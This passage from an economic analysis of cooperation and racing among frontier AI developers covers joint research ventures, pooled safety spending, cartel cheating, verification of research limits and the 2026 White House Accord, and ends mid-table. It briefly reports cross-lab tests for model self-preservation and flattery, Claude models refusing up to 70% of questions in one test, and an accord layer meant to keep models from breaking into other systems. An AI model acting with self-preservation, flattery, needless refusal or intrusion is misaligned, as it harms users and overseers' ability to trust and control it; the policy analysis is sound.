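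Both results fit a model that Michael Katz published in 1986. In it, sharing helps each firm get more from its research, but fierce competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers, so members have less reason to pay for research. The Japanese government often chose firms that had complementary skills and weren't direct rivals. Frontier AI developers have similar technology, which the Japanese findings give us reason to think would make a consortium productive, but they also compete hard for the same customers, which is a reason to expect a weak one. Patent counts would also miss much of what AI developers learn, since developers can keep a training technique secret instead of patenting it.

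### When a joint project frees up scarce resources

Independent firms often try the same research approaches. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) models two firms that choose which of many approaches to fund, when only one will work. Each firm has a limited budget and must pay interest if it borrows more. A joint venture funds each chosen approach only once, pays for it from the combined budget and gives any innovation to both firms.

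Suppose exactly one of ten equally promising approaches will work, and two firms can each afford to try five but choose the same five. Together they pay for ten trials and have a 50% chance of success. A joint venture that tried eight different approaches would raise the chance to 80% and pay for two fewer trials.

The venture might also try just five and keep the rest of the money. Brunner and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how hard the firms compete and on the cost of borrowing. If the firms don't compete very hard, a joint venture makes innovation more likely even when they have plenty of money. If they compete hard, each wants an innovation mainly to get ahead of the other. A joint venture removes that motive, so it makes innovation less likely unless borrowing is expensive enough. When borrowing is that expensive, the venture can make innovation more likely and still spend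 less in total.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't look short of money, given their commitments to buy computing power. But Brunner and colleagues note that the budget in their model could equally be researchers' time or a laboratory's capacity, with outside capacity costing more. Chips and experienced researchers are the obvious equivalents in AI. When these are scarce, an international project that stopped its members from repeating one another's experiments could use the spare chips to try more ideas. A limit on the total number of chips wouldn't prevent that, so the agreement would also have to specify how the project may use the spare chips.

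### One venture or several

A single joint project has very different effects if half the industry stays outside it. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, found that splitting one industry-wide cartelised joint venture into rival ventures sometimes lowers prices further, and that in those cases exactly two ventures are best. Each venture pools its members' work but still has an incentive to beat the other.

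The effect is easy to reproduce with four firms in the version where spillovers act on spending. If nothing leaks between rivals, the results are:

| How four firms organise their research | Total spending | Total cut in each firm's unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent firms | 1,451 | 19.0 |
| One cartelised joint venture | 363 | 19.0 |
| Two rival joint ventures of two firms | 1,994 | 31.6 |

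The two rival ventures make 66% more progress than either of the other arrangements. They cut costs by 26.3 if 20% of each venture's spending leaks to the other, and by 19.0, the same as the single venture, if 50% leaks. Two ventures are therefore at least as fast as one over the range of leakage that seemed reasonable for frontier developers.

That is good for customers but bad for restraint. An American AI project facing a Chinese one would have both the savings from cooperation and a rival to beat. Unless the two projects also agreed on a limit, they could move faster than the separate companies do now.

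The companies in an industry rarely all join a single venture voluntarily. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) cites a survey of 27 cooperative research agreements, none of which included an entire industry. Members can have good reason to keep other companies out, since a cost advantage is worth more when rivals don't share it. Atallah also cites work by Lars-Hendrik Röller and colleagues showing that large firms may prefer not to form ventures with small ones.

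Sematech shows how the rules can do this. It admitted only American-owned firms and turned down an American subsidiary of Hitachi in 1988. At first, equipment makers that developed products with its help couldn't sell them to outsiders for a year. The minimum fee burdened small companies. A firm with $20 million in sales had to pay 5% of that, while one with $5 billion paid 0.3%. Three members left by early 1993, complaining that Sematech had shifted from developing chipmaking processes to giving money to equipment companies. An AI project that set its fees and research agenda to suit the largest developers could draw similar complaints.

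Leaks to outsiders also affect how many firms join. In Atallah's own model, members that share more with one another also leak more to everyone else. When leaks are small or moderate, the venture responds to an increase by admitting more firms, so that fewer outsiders benefit. When leaks are very large, members stop sharing and the venture shrinks. A large international project would gain more from sharing than a small club, but it would need good enough security to keep its members sharing.

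### Promising to join a rival that is ahead

A developer can also promise to give up the race later. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

Such a promise could slow the race before anyone invokes it, if the follower gets part of the prize. In the earlier patent race, giving the loser a fifth of the prize slowed each firm by about 40%. A promise to help the winner without getting a share would not slow the race, because coming second would still be worth nothing.

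Whether the project speeds up or slows down after the follower joins depends on who sets the pace. In the two-stage race, the leader worked on the final stage at a rate of 3.91 while the follower worked on the first stage at 2.51. If they share everything and both work on the final stage at those rates, the combined rate is 6.42, and the project finishes sooner than the leader would have alone. If they instead choose the speed that maximises their joint profit, the combined rate falls to 1.9, about half the leader's old rate. This slowdown also requires that no third developer is close behind. A clause that only requires the follower to "assist" would let the leader choose the pace.

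The leader also has to want the help, and Barba Navaretti, Bussoli and colleagues explain in *Information Sharing, Research Coordination and Membership of Research Joint Ventures* (2002) why that depends on how far ahead it is. A firm with a large lead would rather exploit its discoveries alone, so it gains less from sharing information. But it can save more by closing the weaker laboratory, because less profit is at stake if the remaining one fails. In their data on European joint ventures, the gains were largest when the gap between partners was moderate. Röller and colleagues found instead that American firms gained most from joining others of similar size.

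Neither result suggests that a developer with a large lead would welcome a distant follower, and Atallah notes that technology leaders in Japan were reluctant to join some consortia. A follower could offer chips, which would still be useful to a leader with better techniques. But a developer that uses those chips to train a larger model is doing more capability research, so the merger terms should specify whether the chips may be used for that or only for safety research.

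## Sharing safety research without speeding up capability research

Safety research also protects the rivals of the developer that pays for it, so each developer tends to fund too little. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the outcome as a race to the bottom, in which each company gains speed by cutting its investment in safety. If they all do so, their systems end up less safe than the companies themselves would prefer.

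### Why pooling can raise spending on safety

Suppose two developers are each worth $300 billion, and a catastrophe caused by either one's models would destroy both. If a developer spends y billion dollars on safety research, the chance that its own models cause a catastrophe falls by ½√y percentage points. Spending $1 billion lowers the chance by half a percentage point, and spending $4 billion lowers it by one point.

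A developer working alone stops spending on research when another dollar saves it only a dollar, which happens at about $560 million. If the two developers share their findings, each can use the research the other pays for, so total spending of $Y billion lowers the combined risk by √Y points.

| Findings | Budgets | Total safety spending | Fall in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | $1.1 billion | 0.75 points |
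| Separate | Joint | $4.5 billion | 1.5 points |
| Shared | Separate | $2.25 billion | 1.5 points |
| Shared | Joint | $9 billion | 3 points |

In the earlier illustration, sharing capability findings while keeping separate budgets cut research by about half. Sharing safety findings doubles spending here, because a developer gains when its rival adopts its safety method. Free riding still keeps spending at a quarter of what the developers would choose jointly. Joint budgets therefore raise it, as they do for ordinary research when spillovers are high.

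Pooling also helps with fixed costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that firms will spend less on upfront safety investments as competition increases, because each firm sells less and so gains less from the investment. Developers that need the same test or monitoring tool could split its cost.

The gains from sharing safety research can disappear if the findings also make models more capable, or if making models safe becomes easier and developers release them sooner as a result. Developers that decide together how much safety work to do might also agree on too little.

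### Findings that also raise capability

Some safety methods also improve the product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a safety investment. This method can stop a model from giving toxic or reckless answers, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. If developers pooled improvements to it, they would probably all get better products.

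Incident reports, test results and accounts of failed safeguards are better to share, because they mainly help a developer decide when to withhold a model. Sharing still carries some risk, since a developer can train its model to pass a rival's test, and research on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) can help people write new ones.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes charging developers for cooperation that speeds them up. It builds on Tan's model, in which a developer deploys AGI once its expected value is high enough. If two developers share chips, data or discoveries about model architecture, their systems become more valuable and both reach that point sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. Neither developer pays for the extra danger to everyone else, so Kapelko concludes that such cooperation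 is harmful unless somebody charges for it.

Under the proposal, an intermediary would match developers whose resources complement each other, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. Joining would be voluntary. The fee is meant to equal the expected damage from the acceleration:

fee = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

Here λ is the rate at which safety research makes deployment safer, τ is the time left before deployment, and D is the loss from a catastrophe. The deal multiplies the developers' value by k, and that value grows at rate μ even without the deal. The last factor is the sum of the times by which the deal brings the two deployments forward.

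For example, if λ = 0.2 a year and τ = 5 years, each deployment has a 37% chance of being unsafe. Two developers, each worth $300 billion, make a deal that raises their value by 5%, and that value grows by 50% a year. Each deploys about five weeks sooner, which adds about 0.74 percentage points to its chance of causing a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $600 billion, the fee is $8.8 billion. The deal is worth $30 billion to the developers, so they would pay the fee.

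They would refuse if a catastrophe would cost more than about $2 trillion, because the fee would then exceed $30 billion. A disaster that killed millions of people would cost far more by the usual methods of valuing lives. Charging for the public's losses could therefore stop most deals. That would be the right result by Kapelko's reasoning, but it would leave the fund with little income. Kapelko assumes instead that the gains from cooperation are much larger than any reasonable fee.

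Kapelko also assumes that developers don't arrange deals themselves because of the cost of finding compatible resources, agreeing on who owns the results and checking that the other side complies. Developers that met through the intermediary might later deal directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion from future deals to prevent this, since there are few developers and each would want to keep dealing with the others. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since begun to cooperate on safety without an intermediary, so the cost of arranging deals doesn't prevent all direct cooperation.

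The fund helps only if its research makes AI safer without making it much more capable. Kapelko shows that if leakage into capability exceeds a certain level, arranging more deals can't make the scheme beneficial. In a stricter version of the calculation, any leakage makes the scheme counterproductive once there are enough deals. Kapelko would therefore pay only for projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, using a measure that Ren and colleagues published in 2024.

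Developers could use a similar screen to decide which safety findings to pool. If models that do well on general tests also do well on a particular safety test, a method that raises the safety score may just be making models more capable. But Ren and colleagues designed their measure for benchmarks, so someone would still have to judge each finding.

### Better safety methods and earlier releases

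Even a safety finding that adds nothing to capability can speed up a race. In Gan's model, developers responded to more productive safety research by going faster, which cancelled about a quarter of the benefit. Such a response can also cancel the entire benefit.

Suppose a developer's new model starts with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and testing and repairs remove the remaining risk at a rate of 25% a month. Each month of delay costs the developer $3 billion, and a catastrophe would cost it $300 billion. It stops testing when the risk, p, is so low that more testing would save no more than it costs:

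0.25 × p × 300 = 3

p = 4%

The developer gets the risk down to 4% after about 6.4 months. Suppose a rival shares a training method that halves the starting risk to 10%. The starting risk doesn't appear in the equation, so the developer still releases the model at 4%, but after 3.7 months. It has used the whole benefit of the shared method to release the model nearly three months earlier.

A better way of testing would lower the risk. If testing and repairs worked twice as fast, the developer would stop them after 4.6 months, with the risk at 2%. If it continued for the original 6.4 months, the risk would fall to 0.8%.

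An agreement to share safety methods could therefore include a minimum testing period. If the developer in the example had to test for 6.4 months, halving the starting risk would also halve the risk at release. A fixed 4% ceiling on risk would change nothing, so an agreement that uses a ceiling would have to lower it as methods improve.

### When firms choose safety levels together

A safer product can take customers from a rival, but firms that decide on safety jointly have less reason to compete this way. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, studied the same problem with investments such as cleaner energy or better conditions for farm animals. Several competition authorities were considering whether to let rivals coordinate such investments while still forbidding them to coordinate prices. Schinkel and Spiegel found that allowing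 this could lead to less investment than no agreement would.

In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest and then compete by choosing how much to produce. Customers will pay more for a more sustainable product. If firm 1 invests v₁, the price of its product is

p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' outputs, and γ, like Hinloopen's θ, measures from 0 to 1 how similar the products are. The investment costs rv₁²/2. One more unit of it raises firm 1's output by 2/(4 − γ²) and lowers firm 2's by γ/(4 − γ²). Since a firm that produces q earns q² before paying for its investment, a firm that decides alone invests until

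4q/(4 − γ²) = rv

Two firms that decide jointly subtract the rival's loss:

(4 − 2γ)q/(4 − γ²) = rv

At any given output, the return on investment is lower by a fraction γ/2 when the firms decide jointly. The table shows the results when γ = 0.5, r = 2, and *a* exceeds the unit production cost by 100.

| What the firms decide jointly | Investment by each firm | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
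|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 50.8 | 1,850 |
| Investment | 19.0 | 47.6 | 1,905 |
| Output | 33.3 | 44.4 | 1,852 |
| Both | 20.0 | 40.0 | 2,000 |

When the firms decide jointly how much to invest in sustainability, investment falls by 30%, even though they still compete for customers. Investment is highest when the firms fix output together but decide on investment separately, because sustainability is then their only way to compete. This arrangement is a poor model for AI developers because it restricts output, as a price cartel does, and customers in this example get 13% less of the product.

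*Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare* (Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren, 2022) extended the analysis to investments that also change the cost of production. Joint decisions still lowered investment. Agreements on output could raise investment and benefit customers, but the firms would then earn less than without an agreement, so they wouldn't form one.

The result reverses when enough of each firm's investment also raises demand for its rival's product. This might happen if customers hear that firms have improved their practices but not which firms. If s is the share of investment that has this effect, joint decisions increase investment when s is above γ/2. Hinloopen's threshold for cost-cutting research is the same when firms choose quantities. In the numerical example, the threshold is 0.25, and at s = 0.5 joint decisions raise investment from 25.9 to 37.5.

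Schinkel and Spiegel's model leaves out a shared catastrophe because its firms care only about what customers will pay. Suppose each unit of investment also lowers every firm's expected loss from a catastrophe. A firm then benefits from its own investment through both customer earnings and a lower expected loss. Joint decisions raise investment when the lower expected loss makes up more than γ/(2 + γ) of that benefit, which is 20% when γ is 0.5 and 29% when γ is 0.8.

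The first table in this section left out customers, so joint budgets always raised safety spending there. With customers included, joint budgets make sense for research on catastrophic risks, but they could reduce spending on privacy, reliability and other kinds of safety that mainly help companies win customers.

Tsoy finds that competition has a similar effect on companies that build products with another company's AI model. Fewer accidents lower a company's costs and help it take customers from its rivals. With five companies and γ at 0.8, a small cut in one company's accident costs is worth about 3.7 times as much to that company as to all five together. Each therefore invests more in safety than would maximise their joint profit.

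The supplier of the underlying model may invest too little, however, because it can't recover the full value of its safety work through fees. The companies would together pay for more, but each negotiates its fee separately. When the supplier does invest more, the companies cut back their own safety work, though never by enough to lower the total. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as bad advice and excludes catastrophes.

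An agreement could avoid much of this problem by setting a minimum level of safety and letting each developer go beyond it. In Tsoy's model, an enforced minimum never lowers total safety investment, although a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. The minimum must also exceed what developers would do anyway. Schinkel and Spiegel found that if regulators required only that customers be no worse off, firms deciding jointly would invest as much as they would without an agreement.

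### What developers share now

The main standing arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that develops best practices, supports research and helps its members exchange information. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The agreement doesn't require members to share their models or reveal their training methods.

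Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI doesn't belong, and neither does any startup or smaller company. The article also quotes testimony from the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, because of antitrust law, and had not discussed how to counter it. Urwin had reported that three members were sharing information through the Forum to block distillation, so their exchanges may have gone little further than detection. (The article's authors support a bill that would protect this kind of cooperation, and their institute advised its sponsors.)

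Narrow membership makes less sense for safety findings than for capability findings. Suppose the first example also had a third developer, whose models were just as dangerous and would benefit as much from the research. If the two members gave it the findings from their $9 billion of joint research, the chance of a catastrophe would fall by another 1.5 percentage points. That would be worth $4.5 billion to each member, as long as the outsider didn't use the findings to release its models sooner.

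OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct form of sharing in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. They gave each other API access with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, while OpenAI's tests included jailbreaks and invented facts. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test for invented facts.

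The two companies shared test results and some of their methods, but kept their model weights and training techniques private. Each company got an outside check on its models but little help in building stronger ones. Publishing the results also let customers compare the companies' models, which gives each company more reason to compete on safety. The exercise had no procedure for other companies to join.

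Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they discussed the idea before Amodei's September essay. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and traced the idea to a proposal by Demis Hassabis. The model for the body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

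By late September, the companies had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that nobody had yet defined the body's enforcement powers.

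The most detailed account of the terms comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments. The organisers hadn't decided whether the body would run tests itself or how companies would join. They didn't expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though the body's standards could apply to those developers later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the body would become a barrier to competitors.

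These plans would pool standards and auditing, but each developer would keep its safety research to itself unless it chose to share it. They therefore most closely resemble the joint choice of investment in Schinkel and Spiegel's model, and carry the same danger that members settle on too low a level. The organisers could reduce that danger by making each standard a minimum and publishing the auditors' results, so that customers can see which developers exceed it. A standard for testing before release could also set the minimum testing period that would stop developers from using better safety methods to release earlier.

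US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees its rules. The new body would lack similar backing at first, so a developer that found a testing standard too slow could leave or never join.

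## Making a limit on research hold

Rivals can respond at once when a developer openly leaves an agreement, but a developer that stays in and secretly exceeds the limit is a harder problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

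### What a cheat gains

The bakery owners in the price cartel could police each other easily. Each had agreed to bake 22.5 crates a day. An owner who baked 33.75 instead would push the price down from $55 to $43.75 and make $1,139 that day, up from $1,012.50. The other owner would notice the lower price by evening and could go back to baking 30 crates the next morning. The cheat would gain $127 on the first day and then lose $112.50 every day after that.

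The same calculation works for the two firms that do research to cut their costs. At a spillover rate of 0.1, firm 1's output is

q₁ = (100 + 1.9x₁ − 0.8x₂)/3

and its profit is q₁² − x₁². In the research cartel, both firms do 14.1 units of research. Suppose firm 2 keeps to that and firm 1 does whatever suits it best. Putting in x₂ = 14.1 gives

q₁ = 29.6 + 0.633x₁

Firm 1 adds research until x₁ = 0.633q₁, which happens at x₁ = 31.3 and q₁ = 49.4. Its profit is then 49.4² − 31.3², or about 1,460.

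| | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to 14.1 | 1,284 | 1,284 |
| Firm 1 raises its research to 31.3 | 1,460 | 952 |
| The agreement collapses and both do 27.5 | 1,129 | 1,129 |

If these are yearly profits and firm 2 responds after a year, firm 1 gains 176 once and then loses 155 every year. Cheating pays only if firm 1 values a dollar next year at less than 53 cents today. The bakery's threshold is also 53 cents, but for a dollar tomorrow instead of next year. The temptation is therefore about as strong in both cartels, but they differ in how long cheating can go unnoticed. Even so, at an interest rate of 10%, firm 1 would have to hide its extra research for more than six and a half years to profit from cheating.

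That is reassuring only because the two firms go on competing forever. If firm 1's research could drive firm 2 out of the market, firm 1 would then earn 3,333 a year as a monopolist. At 10% interest, keeping the agreement is worth 14,121 to firm 1, while cheating for a year and then competing is worth 12,748. Each percentage point of chance that the year of cheating drives firm 2 out adds about 220 to the value of cheating, so a chance of just over 6% makes cheating worthwhile.

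If the cheat is certain to win, its position is worth 34,793, and no interest rate makes honesty more profitable than cheating. A fine would have to exceed 20,600 to deter it, about one and a half times what an honest member's business is worth. Penalties after the fact can work when a breach brings only a temporary advantage, but if the advantage could be decisive, the other members have to discover the breach before it succeeds.

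Luck makes cheating harder to detect. In the patent race between two firms, each cartel member had a discovery rate of 0.95 a year, and the best rate for a cheat was 3.65. An honest firm has a 38% chance of making the discovery within six months, compared with 84% for a cheat. Someone who had put the chance that a firm was cheating at 10% should raise it only to 20% after seeing that firm succeed within six months, and the success would already have ended the race. With one firm cheating, the race ends within three months about two-thirds of the time, so a quarterly report would usually come too late.

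### When profit-seeking firms hold back

The calculation so far leaves out the danger of a catastrophe, which gives each firm its own reason to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when that reason is strong enough to keep two firms to a safe pace without a government or a court.

In the model introduced earlier, firm 1's profit at any moment is e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities. Each firm can raise its capability at a rate of at most 1, while the safety threshold rises at rate g. Whenever the leader is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard λ of disaster. Research costs nothing, so the risk of disaster is the only reason to slow down.

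Suppose λ is constant above the threshold and both firms start exactly on it, with a profit of 1. If they rise with the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. If they race, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. With a discount rate of r, the two paths are worth

Safe pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

The safe pace is worth more when λ is above the lower of the two cutoffs given earlier, (1 − g)(α − β). This cutoff is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is what a firm gives up if it slows down alone, because its rival keeps taking its customers.

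The table uses α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and r = 3, with all rates per year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of the safe pace | Value of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | They can't keep to the safe pace permanently |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | Either the safe pace or a race |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | The safe pace; a firm with a lead would no longer race regardless of the danger |

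Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the only outcome below the lower cutoff if the firms are also impatient enough, which in this example requires r + λ to exceed 5. In the top row r + λ is only 3.4, so the proof does not rule out some temporary restraint there.

A hazard of 0.7 means a 50% chance of disaster within a year, and even the lower cutoff of 0.5 means a 39% chance. The cutoffs are this high because racing makes these firms' profits grow 2.7-fold a year. If slowing down reduced each firm's yearly growth by only 10 percentage points, a hazard of 0.1 would be enough. The firms growing fastest are therefore the least likely to restrain themselves.

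Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but neither can get there by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead waits for a rival that never stops racing. The waiting firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only 1.5%, so in this example a modest reason to expect the rival to slow down could be enough to make the firm wait. A public commitment might therefore help, even if no court would enforce it.

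Whoever is ahead also gives something up by holding back. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a leader holds back while its rival races to catch up, and the two advance together only once they are level. A limit that froze the current ranking might be easier for a leader to accept, but the follower would have more reason to break it.

The firms also have to start early. With a hazard of 0.7, two firms that are level will pause to let safety catch up only if this takes no more than about 26 days. If it would take longer, they do better to race and accept the danger. Cutting the discount rate from 3 to 1.1 extends the limit to about three months. Faster safety research also helps, because the firms then give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace. In Gan's model, by contrast, more productive safety research led developers to speed up.

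Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can also sustain the safe pace with a simple threat: if either one departs from it, both race forever. This works if, as before, the safe pace is worth more to each firm than a race. But carrying out the threat hurts everyone, including the firm that kept its word. After a small breach, both firms would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and a developer that expects this has little reason to fear the threat. Smaller penalties, such as a forfeited deposit or a temporary loss of access to shared safety findings, would be more believable.

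The most profitable arrangement isn't necessarily the safe one. If the firms are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold, at some risk of disaster. Outsiders would bear much of that risk, so they shouldn't let the firms set the limit on their own.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

The model so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, but real developers keep their strongest models inside the company for a while. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, and a firm's rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. If the rival then races too, at the same top speed, the lead never shrinks.

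With a hazard of 0.7, racing in secret is worth

B(L) = 0.455 − 0.084e^(−2.2L)

This reaches 0.4, the value of the safe pace, at L = 0.20 years, or about ten weeks. The agreement fails if work can stay hidden for longer than that. The limit is about five weeks at a hazard of 0.6 and 32 weeks at 0.9. At a hazard above 1.0, the firms can keep to the safe pace however long the lag is, though a race remains possible. The exact figures mean little, since the ten weeks become nine months if the discount rate falls to 1.1, but they do give a designer reason to care about how many weeks pass between a breach and its discovery.

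Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the lag by tracking internal models before release. This supports the first step of Amodei's plan more strongly than the general case for outside scrutiny does, but only if the evaluator can tell rivals what it sees.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can stop only once and learn of each other's decision after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. In a second version of the model, each firm suspects that the other is a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, racing is the only outcome. At intermediate levels of trust, making monitoring somewhat faster can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection is faster still. An agreement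 could avoid this standoff by setting one date on which all members must stop, with inspectors already in place.

The time available to respond also shrinks as computing power grows. Suppose that at the start of a pause, a banned advance would take six months of secret work on a small share of a developer's chips. If the developer's computing power doubles every six months, the same share would need about three weeks 18 months later.

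Gan includes this effect in a model of an agreement between two countries. The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, that is possible until month 18.9. Verified safety research on both sides extends the limit to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. A pause on capability research that lets members keep buying chips would therefore need either inspections that become more frequent each year or an expiry date.

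### What inspectors could watch

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with a limit on research, from whistleblowers and search warrants to reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use. The methods draw on four main kinds of evidence, each of which has gaps.

| What inspectors watch | What it can reveal | What it misses |
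|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How many chips a developer has and where they are | What the chips are doing, and any chips the developer hasn't declared |
| Training runs | Whether a developer is training a model above an agreed size | Better methods, small experiments and gains from running a finished model for longer |
| Releases | What customers can use, and how capable it is | Models that stay inside the company |
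| Staff | Projects, instructions and intentions that leave no trace in the hardware | Work that few people know about, or that AI systems do |

Chips are the easiest place to start. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors with access to data centers could count the chips and install cameras right away. They propose tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because a developer can now spread one training run over many sites. They think inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

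A developer can also keep a register of the work its chips do, which inspectors check by rerunning some of that work. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. For example, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of those, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running all year. Whether that is enough for a serious breach depends on where the agreement sets its limit.

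Most of the data for such a register probably exists already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects frontier companies to track their computing power closely, because large training runs need months of planning and reserved hardware. Deciding which category each use belongs in is harder. An experiment on making a model more reliable could count as either safety or capability research, and a developer that classifies its own work can move it from one category to the other. Outsiders who estimate computing power from a company's spending can't tell which category it was used for.

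A fixed ceiling on training compute also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Over the period Mertens and colleagues studied, a developer that stayed under the same ceiling could have ended with a model that would have needed 7.5 times as much computing power at the start. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which a limit on training doesn't cover. If dangerous amounts of such reasoning need large clusters, inspectors may already be monitoring the buildings where it would happen. The paper concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months.

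Releases are the only evidence that anyone can check without the developer's permission, but they come at the end of development. A developer could stop releasing models, appear to comply, and spend the pause building the next one. A limit on releases alone would protect the public from deployed models but would not stop companies from racing to develop new ones internally.

People can report all of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that whistleblower programs and similar checks need little preparation, while technical checks still need research and trials. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim. But these methods become less useful as AI does more of the research. A secret project that once needed fifty engineers might need five, leaving fewer people who could report it. *The Closing Window* also warns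 that restrictions aimed at human researchers become far less effective once AI systems can do the work.

Scher and Thiergart are mainly concerned with governments that want to deceive each other. An agreement among American companies should be easier to check, because evaluators with badges and laptops can see the code, the register of chip use and the unreleased models together. They point out that this sort of access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. (The evaluators' reports could also help to prove in court that the companies had an agreement.)

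### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding. It asks each company for four layers of control:

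1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing independently.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

The auditor's task is narrow. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the accord's text, the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed.

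None of the four layers limits how fast a signatory can develop AI. A signatory could double its capability research, train a much larger model and release it the same week without breaking any of its commitments, as long as its monitoring worked. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed but told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

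It could still be a useful start, because the first layer requires each company to know what its unreleased models can do. Rivals would need that information to detect a breach of a real limit, but at present it goes to the company's own directors. If the auditors also sent a common body monthly figures for each company's internal capabilities and the share of its computing power used for capability research, the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model would fall to about a month. In the example above, that is just short enough to sustain a safe pace at a hazard of 0.6. Nvidia could add another check by reporting how many chips it sells to each developer, though the Accord doesn't call for this.

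The Accord came without dates, so officials met the companies on 3 December to set some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the results:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
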